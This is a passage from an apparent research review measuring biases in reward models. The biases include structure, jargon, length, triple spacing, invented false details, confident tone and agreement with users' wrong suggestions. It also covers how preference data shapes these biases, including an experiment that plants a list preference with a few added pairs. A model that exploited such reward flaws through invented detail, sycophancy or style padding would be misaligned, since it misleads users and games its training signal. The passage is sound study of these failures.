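The reward models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about equally often, so miscalibration was low, at roughly 13 to 15%. Judged by skew alone, this would have looked like the worst bias in the study. However, the low miscalibration is weaker evidence of agreement on individual questions than it seems. If models and people each favored the structured answer 89.5% of the time and their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would still disagree on only 19% of pairs. The models may therefore reflect people's general preference for lists without predicting well when people prefer an answer without them.

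The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version of an answer in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. In one example, a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Miscalibration was above 50%. It would have been 49% if the models and people had chosen independently at those two rates, so the models' choices on these pairs gave essentially no information about which answer people preferred.

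Part of the disagreement between the models and people arises because the annotators often disagreed with each other. Three people choosing at random between two answers would score about 75% on the paper's measure of annotator agreement. The annotators scored 77.3% on jargon and 71.9% on length, so the majority choice for any one pair is unreliable. The overall rates are more reliable, and they differ clearly between models and people on both features. For length, the models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

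Vagueness had a skew of about 61% and miscalibration above 50%. Annotators agreed more here, at 85.7%, so noisy votes are a less likely explanation. The rewriting is a bigger concern. GPT-4o made the vague answers by touching on many aspects of a topic without detail. In the paper's example, this produced a series of short labelled points, while the specific answer was in ordinary paragraphs. Since these models score the more structured answer higher almost nine times out of ten, their apparent preference for vagueness may be partly due to structure.

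Across all five features in the study, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The reward models tended to choose the altered answers, while people tended slightly to avoid them. On structure, however, which is the feature closest to markdown, the models' choices matched people's well.

### Searching for preferences nobody thought to test

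All these experiments test for preferences that researchers already suspected, so they can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy built an automated search for such preferences and ran it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for help with Python errors. Several open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. It isn't told that the aim is to find biases, because it might then just list the well-known ones.

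The next step tests each proposed feature with minimal edits that add or remove it. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising candidates, has a language model write variations on them, and tests again.

One chain of variations led to a feature that few people would have put on a list:

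| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The chain began with a chance typo in one sampled answer. Repeated words lowered the reward but survived the first round because the search selects for the best trade-offs between a high reward and a low score from the judge, and they scored 0% with the judge, the lowest possible. The next variation raised the reward.

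These figures come from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics. Triple spacing also raised rewards on most other conversational topics that called for plain text. It adds no information and makes an answer harder to read, so rewarding it looks like an error. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% probability of winning, which is enough to decide between similar answers but not to make up for a bad answer.

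Invented detail had a much larger effect. In the search, the model favoured answers to questions about plausible events that never happened when they included a short quotation from a named official and no citation. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader preference and tested answers with specific but false details about the fictitious event. The details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, equivalent to a 93% probability of winning, but the judge preferred these answers only 15.6% of the time.

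This result concerns content more than style, since the false details make an answer wrong, but it helps explain why richly detailed answers do well. A reward model can't look anything up, and a specific false date resembles a specific true one. Detail is often a sign of knowledge on ordinary questions, but the best answer about an event that never took place gives no details of it.

The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidates in seven of those topics. Ten of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge on prompts that the search had not used. The candidates include ending a reply about Python code with "Hope this helps!" and writing long paragraphs in a list of TikTok ideas.

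Because the definition depends on one judge, it can count a reasonable preference as a bias. For example, one candidate is adding brief explanations of technical terms in brackets, which many readers would welcome. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy removed candidates they did not consider undesirable to people, but they collected no human votes like those in the jargon experiment. Some candidates need such votes to show whether people dislike them, though triple spaces and invented facts do not.

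*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related search on RM-Mistral-7B. It used 50 pairs of answers to identify six features that might raise the score without improving the answer, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. The preference for such language resembles the jargon preference that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in models with different training data. With only 50 pairs, the list is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for estimating how common each preference is.

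### Phrasing typical of one language model

Two answers can match in length, formatting and facts and still sound as if different chatbots wrote them. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to such differences, using the same five models as in their length experiments.

They measured phrasing through likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text in its own habitual wording tends to get a higher one. For a language model m, a prompt x and a response y, the calculation is

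s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s(x, y) over the other models

Dividing by the number of bytes makes the values comparable between language models that tokenize text differently. Subtracting the median corrects for commonplace sentences, which are likely under every model. Suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −0.50 per byte under one model and a median of −0.56 under the others. The difference of +0.06 means the response's wording is more typical of that model than of the rest of the panel.

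The panel had ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Fein's team took 2,400 real user prompts with two responses each. The responses were written by 24 language models. For each reward model and each panel member, they computed the rank correlation between the reward and Δs. The table shows eight of the ten panel members.

| Panel member | Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | Skywork-V2 Qwen3 8B | Skywork-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | Ai2 Llama 8B | DeBERTa |
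|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
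| Mean size, all ten | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in reward ranks associated with a feature. The average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to about 1%. Fein and colleagues report that the strongest individual correlations are 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16%. The largest in their tables is 0.37, or about 14%, between Qwen2.5-7B's phrasing and the smallest Skywork model's reward ranks.

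Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the habits of whichever language models wrote their training data. The table doesn't show that reward models favour the phrasing of their own base models. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B has a correlation of only 0.06 with its base model's phrasing and 0.17 with Llama-3.1-8B's. The one built on Qwen3-0.6B slightly disfavours its base model's phrasing. All five reward models have their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's phrasing.

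One of those five, DeBERTa, dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it can't have learned to favor Qwen2.5's writing from examples of it. Either Qwen2.5-7B's writing closely resembles that of earlier assistants whose answers DeBERTa was trained on, or Qwen2.5-7B gives relatively more probability to better answers. In the second case, the correlation would partly reflect quality, which a reward model should reward.

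The negative correlations may also reflect answer quality. The Skywork models give lower scores to phrasing typical of Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model, and the smallest Skywork model does the same for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. A good reward model would show this pattern if weak answers resemble what weak models write. But quality can't be the full explanation, because phrasing typical of Gemma-3-12B, one of the more capable models in the panel, has no notable positive correlation with scores from any of the five reward models.

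The calculation also pools answers to all 2,400 prompts, which can distort a correlation, as it did with length. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers about code, whatever their quality, and Qwen2.5-7B predicts code better than the rest of the panel. The reward would then correlate with Qwen2.5-7B's phrasing even if phrasing never affected the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues got significant correlations with other averages, units of length and panels, but none of those checks separates prompts or holds quality fixed.

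A stricter test on the same data would compare the difference in reward between each prompt's two responses with the difference in their Δs values, which would remove the effect of anything that depends only on the prompt. To rule out differences in quality as well, several language models would have to reword one correct answer without changing its content, as in the matched tests of bold type.

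## Confident tone and agreement with the user

Hedging means wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". Unlike bold type or triple spaces, it affects how much a reader should trust an answer, so a preference for or against it isn't a bias in itself. Hedging improves a wrong answer but makes a right one slightly worse. Similarly, agreeing with the user is good only when the user is right. Tests of either feature therefore have to compare how a reward model scores it in right and wrong answers.

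### The order a competent model should produce

Fein and colleagues set out the ranking they expect from a reward model that is capable of the task in question. Here C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and +U marks an added expression of uncertainty:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

The ranking puts direct correct answers first because the reader can use them at once, followed by hedged correct answers. Hedged wrong answers come third, above direct wrong ones, because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check. The ranking allows ties, so a reward model that ignored hedging and scored only correctness would also satisfy it.

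A little arithmetic shows why the last inequality matters. Suppose a policy's answer is right with probability p. Let a be the cost of hedging a right answer, r(C) − r(C+U), and let b be the gain from hedging a wrong one, r(I+U) − r(I). Hedging has the higher expected reward when

(1 − p) · b > p · a, or p < b / (a + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, hedging earns the policy a higher expected reward whenever its chance p of being right is below two-thirds. If b is negative and a is positive, hedging lowers the expected reward at every value of p, so training on that reward gives the policy no incentive to hedge.

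### Hedged answers against direct ones

Fein and colleagues tested the ranking on about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (school maths), MMLU (57 academic subjects), BigBench (18 mixed tasks) and PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options). Each answer has a direct version beginning "The answer is" and a hedged version beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used the same five reward models as in the padding test.

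The table averages the four datasets with equal weight. The last column is the penalty the paper reports, which is the second column minus the third.

| Model | Correct beats wrong, both direct | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 40.1 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 52.1 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 53.1 | 12.5 | 23.1 |
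| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 45.7 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 58.7 | 28.1 | 5.3 | 30.6 |

On average, all five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, which reverses the last inequality. The Skywork Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only about 5% of the time, and only 0.7% of the time on school maths.

The paper gives the average accuracy loss as 22.6%, but this figure is the mean of five penalties measured in percentage points. As a share of each model's starting accuracy, the average loss is about a third, and the smallest Skywork model loses more than half of its starting accuracy.

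Two of the Skywork models are below 50% in the third column, so they score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. At 50%, the penalty for hedging roughly cancels the gain from being correct. The other Skywork model and the Ai2 model are only slightly above 50%.

The one exception to the general pattern is the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time, as the ranking requires. On school maths it did so only 5.6% of the time, so its average does not show how differently it behaved on the two.

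Length is a small confound in this test, because the hedge adds seven words and four of these models give padded answers lower scores. It is unlikely to be the main cause of the penalty, though. The padded maths solutions were about 300 words longer than the originals, yet every Skywork model penalised them less than it penalised this one hedge. A neutral opening with the same number of words would settle the question. Testing a wider range of hedges would also help, since a model might penalise this particular phrase more than "probably".

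### Whether a preference for directness is a fault

An assistant that hedges every answer is tiresome to someone who just wants the boiling point of water, and the hedges don't help the reader find the answers that are wrong. The ranking therefore puts the direct correct answer first, so preferring that answer is not a mistake. Under this ranking, a reward model errs if its penalty for hedging outweighs correctness, or if it prefers direct answers that are wrong.

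The Skywork Llama model scores the direct version of a wrong answer above the hedged version about 95% of the time, but it scores the wrong answer above the correct one in only about 27% of direct pairs. If the same wrong answers appear in both comparisons, then in at least two-thirds of cases the model ranks the wrong answer below the correct one and still scores it higher without the hedge. Scoring the direct version higher would make sense if the model had mistaken the wrong answer for a correct one, but that can't explain these cases.

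Fein and colleagues also tested whether the preference for directness depends on each model's knowledge. They compared direct and hedged versions of the correct answer, separately for questions the model ranks correctly and questions it gets wrong. The table again shows averages over the four datasets.

| Model | Direct preferred when the model is right | Direct preferred when the model is wrong |
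|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 | 94.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 98.8 | 90.7 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| DeBERTa | 69.8 | 54.0 |

If a model preferred direct answers because it could identify them as correct, the second figure would be much lower than the first. For the Skywork models, the two differ by only 4 to 8 points, so their preference for directness barely depends on whether they can identify the correct answer. The Ai2 model does better, mostly because of PlausibleQA, where it preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it was right and 23.5% when it was wrong. A reward model's preference for directness can therefore depend on whether it can identify the correct answer, at least on one kind of question.

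"Preference for plain statements" may describe these models better than "preference for confidence". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Human choices in preference datasets were similarly biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. Fein's hedging test doesn't include added expressions of certainty, so it can't show whether the newer models would also score "I am absolutely certain" below a plain statement.

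The human votes give some support to the defence of directness, because they suggest that people dislike hedges. But a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell a useful warning from needless caution, so votes like these are good evidence of which tone people enjoy and much weaker evidence of whether the doubt was justified.

### Labels for stated confidence

Researchers can also add an explicit confidence rating to an answer without changing its wording, as a hedge would. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response in the RewardBench pairs, along with an instruction that explained the scale from 0 to 10. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were from 0 to 3.

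In two comparisons, the reward model scored the same response twice, once with a high confidence rating and once with a low one. The main examples were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained chat model used as a scorer. Both consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, whether the response was the chosen or rejected one in its pair. This is clearly a mistake only for rejected responses, since high confidence suits a good answer.

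Leng and colleagues then gave the chosen response a low rating and the rejected response a high one. Both models picked the rejected response much more often than they had without ratings. Every other reward model they tested also favoured high ratings, though the effect was weaker without the instruction about the scale, so some of the preference may depend on whether the prompt makes the rating look like part of the task.

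Fein and colleagues adapted this test in 2026, replacing the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because some models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they first recorded whether the reward model gave the correct option the highest score. They then attached each of the three labels to the correct answer and noted which version scored highest. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the model had got the question right.

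A perfect model would prefer "high" on every question it gets right and "low" on every question it gets wrong, for a correlation of 1. If the label a model preferred were unrelated to whether it got the question right, the correlation would be about 0 and the model would be useless. A model that always preferred "high" would be equally useless, but its correlation would be undefined because the label never varied.

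| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

Even the best of these correlations is modest. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. It prefers the "high" label on 63 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 it gets wrong, and prefers "low" on the rest. The correlation between being right and preferring "high" is 0.350, the same as the Skywork Llama model's, yet this model prefers "high" on 60% of the questions it gets wrong.

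The correlation also doesn't measure the general level of confidence. A model that preferred "medium" when right and "low" when wrong would have a correlation of 1. Pooling the datasets can mislead too, as it did with length, because a model could get a positive correlation just by preferring "high" on the datasets where it is more accurate.

The Skywork Llama model has the highest correlation here but the second-largest penalty for hedging. Its scores partly reflect a label placed after the answer, but they drop when a response opens with doubt, almost regardless of the model's knowledge. A single "overconfidence" score would hide this difference between labels and openings.

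### Following a user's suggestion

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user rather than be accurate. Fein and colleagues tested a simple form of it. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's question and checked whether the reward model then preferred that answer. The suggested answer was correct in some runs and wrong in others.

The main results cover only the questions on which each model scores the correct option highest when there is no suggestion. This restriction matters because deferring to the user may be reasonable when a model can't identify the correct option on its own. On these questions, a model that reliably identifies the correct option should follow 0% of the wrong suggestions and 100% of the correct ones.

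| Model | Follows wrong suggestions | Follows correct suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 58.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 40.9 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 41.3 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | −3.1 |

The larger Skywork models resist wrong suggestions best, but a single sentence from the user still changes their choice on about a quarter to a third of the questions they had got right. The Ai2 model accepts nearly every correct suggestion and most of the wrong ones. Whether the user is right makes almost no difference to DeBERTa.

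When the user suggested the correct answer, the Skywork Llama model stopped ranking it first 10.7% of the time, even though it had ranked that answer first on all these questions without the suggestion. Sycophancy can't explain this, because a model that simply deferred to the user would have kept the answer nearly every time, as the Ai2 model did. Some of the changes under wrong suggestions may therefore come from a general sensitivity to added text in the prompt rather than a tendency to agree with the user.

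The filter also lets through some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. It will get about 10 of those right by chance, so 10 of the 70 questions that pass the filter, or 14%, are ones it doesn't know. Deferring to the user on those would be reasonable. If the real share were also 14%, lucky guesses could explain more than half of the larger Qwen3 model's 23.7% but only a quarter of the Ai2 model's 58.3%.

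How often a model favours a user's wrong suggestion also depends on the subject. The Skywork Llama model followed 11.7% of wrong suggestions on PlausibleQA, 23.9% on MMLU, 30.5% on BigBench and 51.0% on school maths. The Ai2 model followed 26.5% on PlausibleQA and 75.6% on maths. One likely reason is that the maths answers contain no working. The reward model sees only a final number, so even when it ranks the right one first, the margin may be so narrow that a small bonus for agreement can reverse the ranking.

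Deference also has a benefit. On questions the models get wrong without help, a correct suggestion led the Ai2 model to the right answer 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 27% to 50% for the Skywork Llama model. If users were nearly always right, the Ai2 model's behaviour would produce better rankings. It is still a poor trait in a reward model, because users most need correction when they are wrong.

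### Beyond one-line answers

Fein's hedging, confidence and agreement tests all use short answers to questions with a known solution. In an ordinary reply, a hedge usually applies to one claim among many, such as a date or a dosage, and the surrounding text may explain the doubt. A reward model that penalizes a blanket "I'm not entirely sure" might penalize a specific, well-explained doubt less. The agreement test also doesn't cover flattery or approval of a bad plan.

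*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined confident tone in open-ended replies. GPT-4o wrote two replies from opposing standpoints to each of 24 prompts about values, such as whether family is important. It then rewrote every reply in 16 styles, which combined high or low levels of confidence, verbosity, reading difficulty and warmth. Two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters each, one based on Llama and one on Qwen3, scored the replies, as did four general language models acting as judges.

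Without any information about the user, the scorers tended to favour confident and verbose language, so their preference for a confident tone isn't limited to quiz questions. But this preference is harder to call an error here because these prompts have no correct answer. Some people want a confident reply on such subjects, and the benchmark's simulated users are evenly split between the two tones.

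A more telling test is whether a scorer can change its preference for a user who wants the opposite. When Ghate and colleagues supplied a full profile of the user's values and tastes, even the best scorers picked the matching reply less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences in the prompt, the best result was above 99%. The second figure overstates the scorers' ability, because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under the same conditions. Both results also combine all four style features with values, so they don't show how well a scorer adapts to a user who prefers hedging.

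For agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, replaced the short templates with generated responses. They used factual questions in which the user either proposes a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored all 128, and the team calculated the gap

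Δ(x) = average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses

For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the average response endorsing the mistake scored higher than the average response correcting it. The share was similar across reward models with different designs and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant.

This range measures something different from the Skywork models' rates in the short-answer test, although the figures look close. Shapira and colleagues did not remove questions that the reward models couldn't answer, so some positive gaps reflect a lack of knowledge rather than deference. A response that corrects the user may also be longer, more hedged or less warm than one that agrees, and any of these differences could affect the score. Scoring the same 128 responses without the user's mistaken suggestion in the prompt would help to separate the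 causes. If the wrong answers still scored higher, the user's opinion would not be the reason.

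## Where the preferences come from

A reward model can learn a preference for rich style from its training labels or inherit it from the language model it was trained from. Kunlun published its first preference set, so outsiders can inspect the labels and retrain on them to see how much of the bias reappears. The Shanghai AI Laboratory kept InternLM2-Reward's data private, so outsiders have much less evidence about the source of any bias in that model.

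### Inside Skywork's first preference set

The set that Liu and colleagues at Kunlun assembled in 2024 has 81,973 pairs from public sources.

| Source | Pairs | Share | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | People |

People labelled only 17% of the pairs. ArmoRM, itself a reward model, ranked almost three-quarters.

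A chat model wrote the Magpie prompts. It was given only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued the text with a plausible question and then an answer. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Kunlun then averaged the two scores in each pair and kept the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. Half of the Magpie pairs it kept are maths.

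Kunlun noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above answers from 70-billion-parameter ones. To correct for this, it subtracted 0.1 from every score in the small model's set and 0.05 from every score in one of the other sets. Subtracting a constant from a whole set changes which pairs are selected for training but not which answer in a pair scored higher, so the training data kept ArmoRM's ranking within each pair.

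WildGuardMix also links length to winning, independently of ArmoRM. Many of its prompts sound alarming but are harmless, so a full answer should beat a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that in 29% of these pairs, the chosen answer is at least twice as long as the refusal. The longer answer is the right choice, but a reward model can still learn from such pairs that longer is better.

### From ArmoRM's scores to Skywork's

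A new reward model trained on ArmoRM's judgments learns to predict them, including any part that depends on presentation. In the matched tests by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM scored the version with bold type higher 98% of the time but showed no preference about lists. If responses with bold type win more often than their quality alone would explain, the new model can lower its loss by scoring bold type higher.

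Taking the best and worst of five answers widens the gap in such features between the chosen and rejected answers. The highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two draws. If a feature rises linearly with ArmoRM's score, the chosen and rejected answers will differ in it about twice as much as two random answers would. The same is true of quality, so the labels also become less noisy.

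ArmoRM's developers trained it on a mixture of about 700,000 preference pairs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced more than half of the labels. Zhang and colleagues compared the preferred and unpreferred responses in this mixture and in two other collections.

| Collection | Labeller | Words | Contains a list | Contains bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000-pair mixture | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 2.4% / 1.7% |
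| Chatbot Arena votes | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval comparisons | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |

*Each cell gives preferred / unpreferred responses.*

People tend to prefer the same features as GPT-4, though less strongly. The counts don't separate the effect of style from that of quality, since better answers may contain more bold type.

Inheritance can't fully explain the preferences, because Skywork's first models are more sensitive to style than ArmoRM. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 RM-Bench results, ArmoRM has a style gap of 24.6 points, compared with 46.8 for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. The two ways of averaging RM-Bench scores may account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

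One likely reason is that a verdict doesn't record why an answer won. The new model has to relearn whatever ArmoRM can detect about a derivation from wins and losses alone, while headings and length are easy to learn. The maths result fits this explanation. ArmoRM ranked the maths pairs without a known solution to check against, and maths was the worst domain for the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

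### Why the corrective pairs fell short

Kunlun included OffsetBias to counter reliance on cues such as length. The dataset's rejected responses are fluent but contain a specific flaw. In one pair, the prompt asks for a way to reduce water pollution. The chosen response is a single sentence about disposing of hazardous materials properly, and the rejected one is a long, formatted list of ways to reduce air pollution.

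A reward model can rank this pair correctly by penalizing the wrong topic, without changing how it scores lists in general. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing reward model made by training FsfairX further on OffsetBias data. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

Wang and colleagues estimated what such pairs contribute within Skywork's own mixture. They took their Gemma 2 9B reward model, trained on the v0.2 data, and sampled many slightly altered copies of it. For each training pair, they checked whether the copies that fitted the pair better also had a lower loss on RM-Bench. If they did, giving the pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss. The statistic, called a susceptibility, is

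χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The table shows averages for two of the sources. Susceptibilities should average zero over the whole dataset, but the published estimates don't quite, so these figures have the overall average subtracted.

| Source | Chat, easy | Chat, hard | Maths, easy | Maths, hard |
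|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | +0.026 | −0.047 | +0.017 | −0.023 |
| Magpie Ultra | −0.012 | +0.022 | −0.004 | +0.010 |

Giving OffsetBias more weight makes the model worse where style agrees with correctness and better where they conflict, as a corrective dataset should. Giving more weight to Magpie Ultra, the second-largest source, has the opposite effect. An OffsetBias pair has about twice the effect of a Magpie Ultra pair in chat and nearly three times the effect in maths, but Wang's filtered data contain 22,624 Magpie Ultra pairs and only 8,304 OffsetBias pairs.

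Multiplying each source's effect per example by its number of examples gives a rough total. By this measure, OffsetBias cancels about 80% of Magpie Ultra's pull towards style in chat, about all of it in maths and 60% in code, which leaves little to offset any other source. These are estimates for small changes in weight around one trained model, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

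Magpie Ultra's pairs may teach style because many are easy to tell apart. Kunlun's paper lists one chat model, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, as the writer of both responses. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the rejected responses to a base model, which has no chat training, and their examples support this. The rejected responses trail off and contain stray formatting markers, while the chosen ones put a heading on every step. A reward model can rank such a pair by tidiness without following the maths.

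Kunlun later trained separate reward models on individual public datasets. The model trained on Magpie Ultra averaged 58.6 on RM-Bench, while the one trained on a related dataset that used Llama 3.1 70B averaged 72.1.

### Planting a preference for lists

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't prove that labels cause a style preference. Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test using UltraFeedback, a public set of response pairs with GPT-4 labels. They deleted every pair containing the feature under study, then added a few pairs that differed only in that feature, always marking the response that had it as chosen. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and ran the matched tests.

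| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The two columns come from separate sets of models. The full set had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference for them. Bold type took more pairs, since the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% is within the noise of a 200-pair test.

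The experiment made a preference for the feature unusually easy to learn and detect. The two responses in each added pair differed only in that feature, so the model could lower its loss on those pairs only by rewarding it. The deletions had also removed every pair that might have discouraged this preference, and the test pairs were built the same way as the added ones. One per cent of ordinary, messy preference data would probably have a smaller effect.

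The result also helps explain why OffsetBias, which makes up a tenth of Skywork's data, had so little effect on the preference for lists. Its responses differ in topic, accuracy and length as well as format, so a model can fit its labels in many ways.

### Feature counts in the chosen responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for similar imbalances in 2,500 pairs from Skywork's training data. When only one response was structured, for instance as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The paper calls these human choices, but most of Skywork's labels came from ArmoRM.

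ArmoRM scored lists neither higher nor lower when nothing else differed, so the 65.5% probably reflects other traits of structured responses, such as being fuller or being the tidy response in a Magpie Ultra pair. A labeller can therefore often choose responses with a feature without rewarding the feature itself, and a new model trained on those labels may still learn to reward it.

Reward models trained on this data chose the structured version in 89.5% of rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues read such results as a sign that models exaggerate patterns in their data. But that figure isn't directly comparable to the 65.5% in the training labels. A model that could detect only structure would match those labels by learning a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, for structured responses. Rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure. If their remaining reward differences had a standard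 deviation of 0.5, a model with this bonus would choose the structured version in Φ(1.28), or 90%, of these pairs, even though it matched the training labels exactly.

The preference for jargon is harder to explain this way. In rewritten pairs, the models chose the response with more jargon nearly as often as such responses were preferred in the labels, and more than twice as often as the human judges chose it. Here the models seem to have learned the labels reasonably well, but the labels differ from what people want.

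For length and vagueness, the training labels don't explain the models' preferences. Each feature had about the same correlation with the labels as with the human votes on rewritten pairs. Those voters mostly chose the shorter version, but the models tended to score the longer one higher. Either the longer rewrites contained something else that the models reward, or some of the preference came from outside the labels.

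### InternLM2's private pairs and its loss

The InternLM2 data allow no such counts. Kunlun's papers describe the 2.4 million pairs as a mixture of human and AI labels, mainly in English and Chinese. The training objective is public, and its ranking part is

loss = −(1 − 2 · max(P − 0.5, 0))^γ · log P

where P is the probability the model gives to the chosen response. With γ = 2, the first factor leaves a pair at P = 0.9 with 4% of its ordinary loss, while a pair at or below 0.5 keeps all of it.

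A small calculation suggests that this strengthens style bias, even though pairs that style settles easily soon contribute little to the loss. A model that detects only length, trained on pairs in which the longer response wins 60% of the time, learns a length bonus of 0.41 under the plain Bradley-Terry loss. With γ = 2, the bonus rises to 0.63, which gives the longer response about a 65% probability of winning. The bonus rises because extra confidence reduces the loss on pairs the longer response wins faster than it increases the loss on the other 40%.

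A real model's score also depends on the content, so the actual effect could be smaller or reversed. InternLM2-20B has a near-zero style gap in maths but a very large one in chat. The same loss applied to both, which suggests that the loss isn't the main influence.

### How Kunlun rebuilt its data

For the second generation, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained some text written by language models. The team then curated the pairs in two stages.

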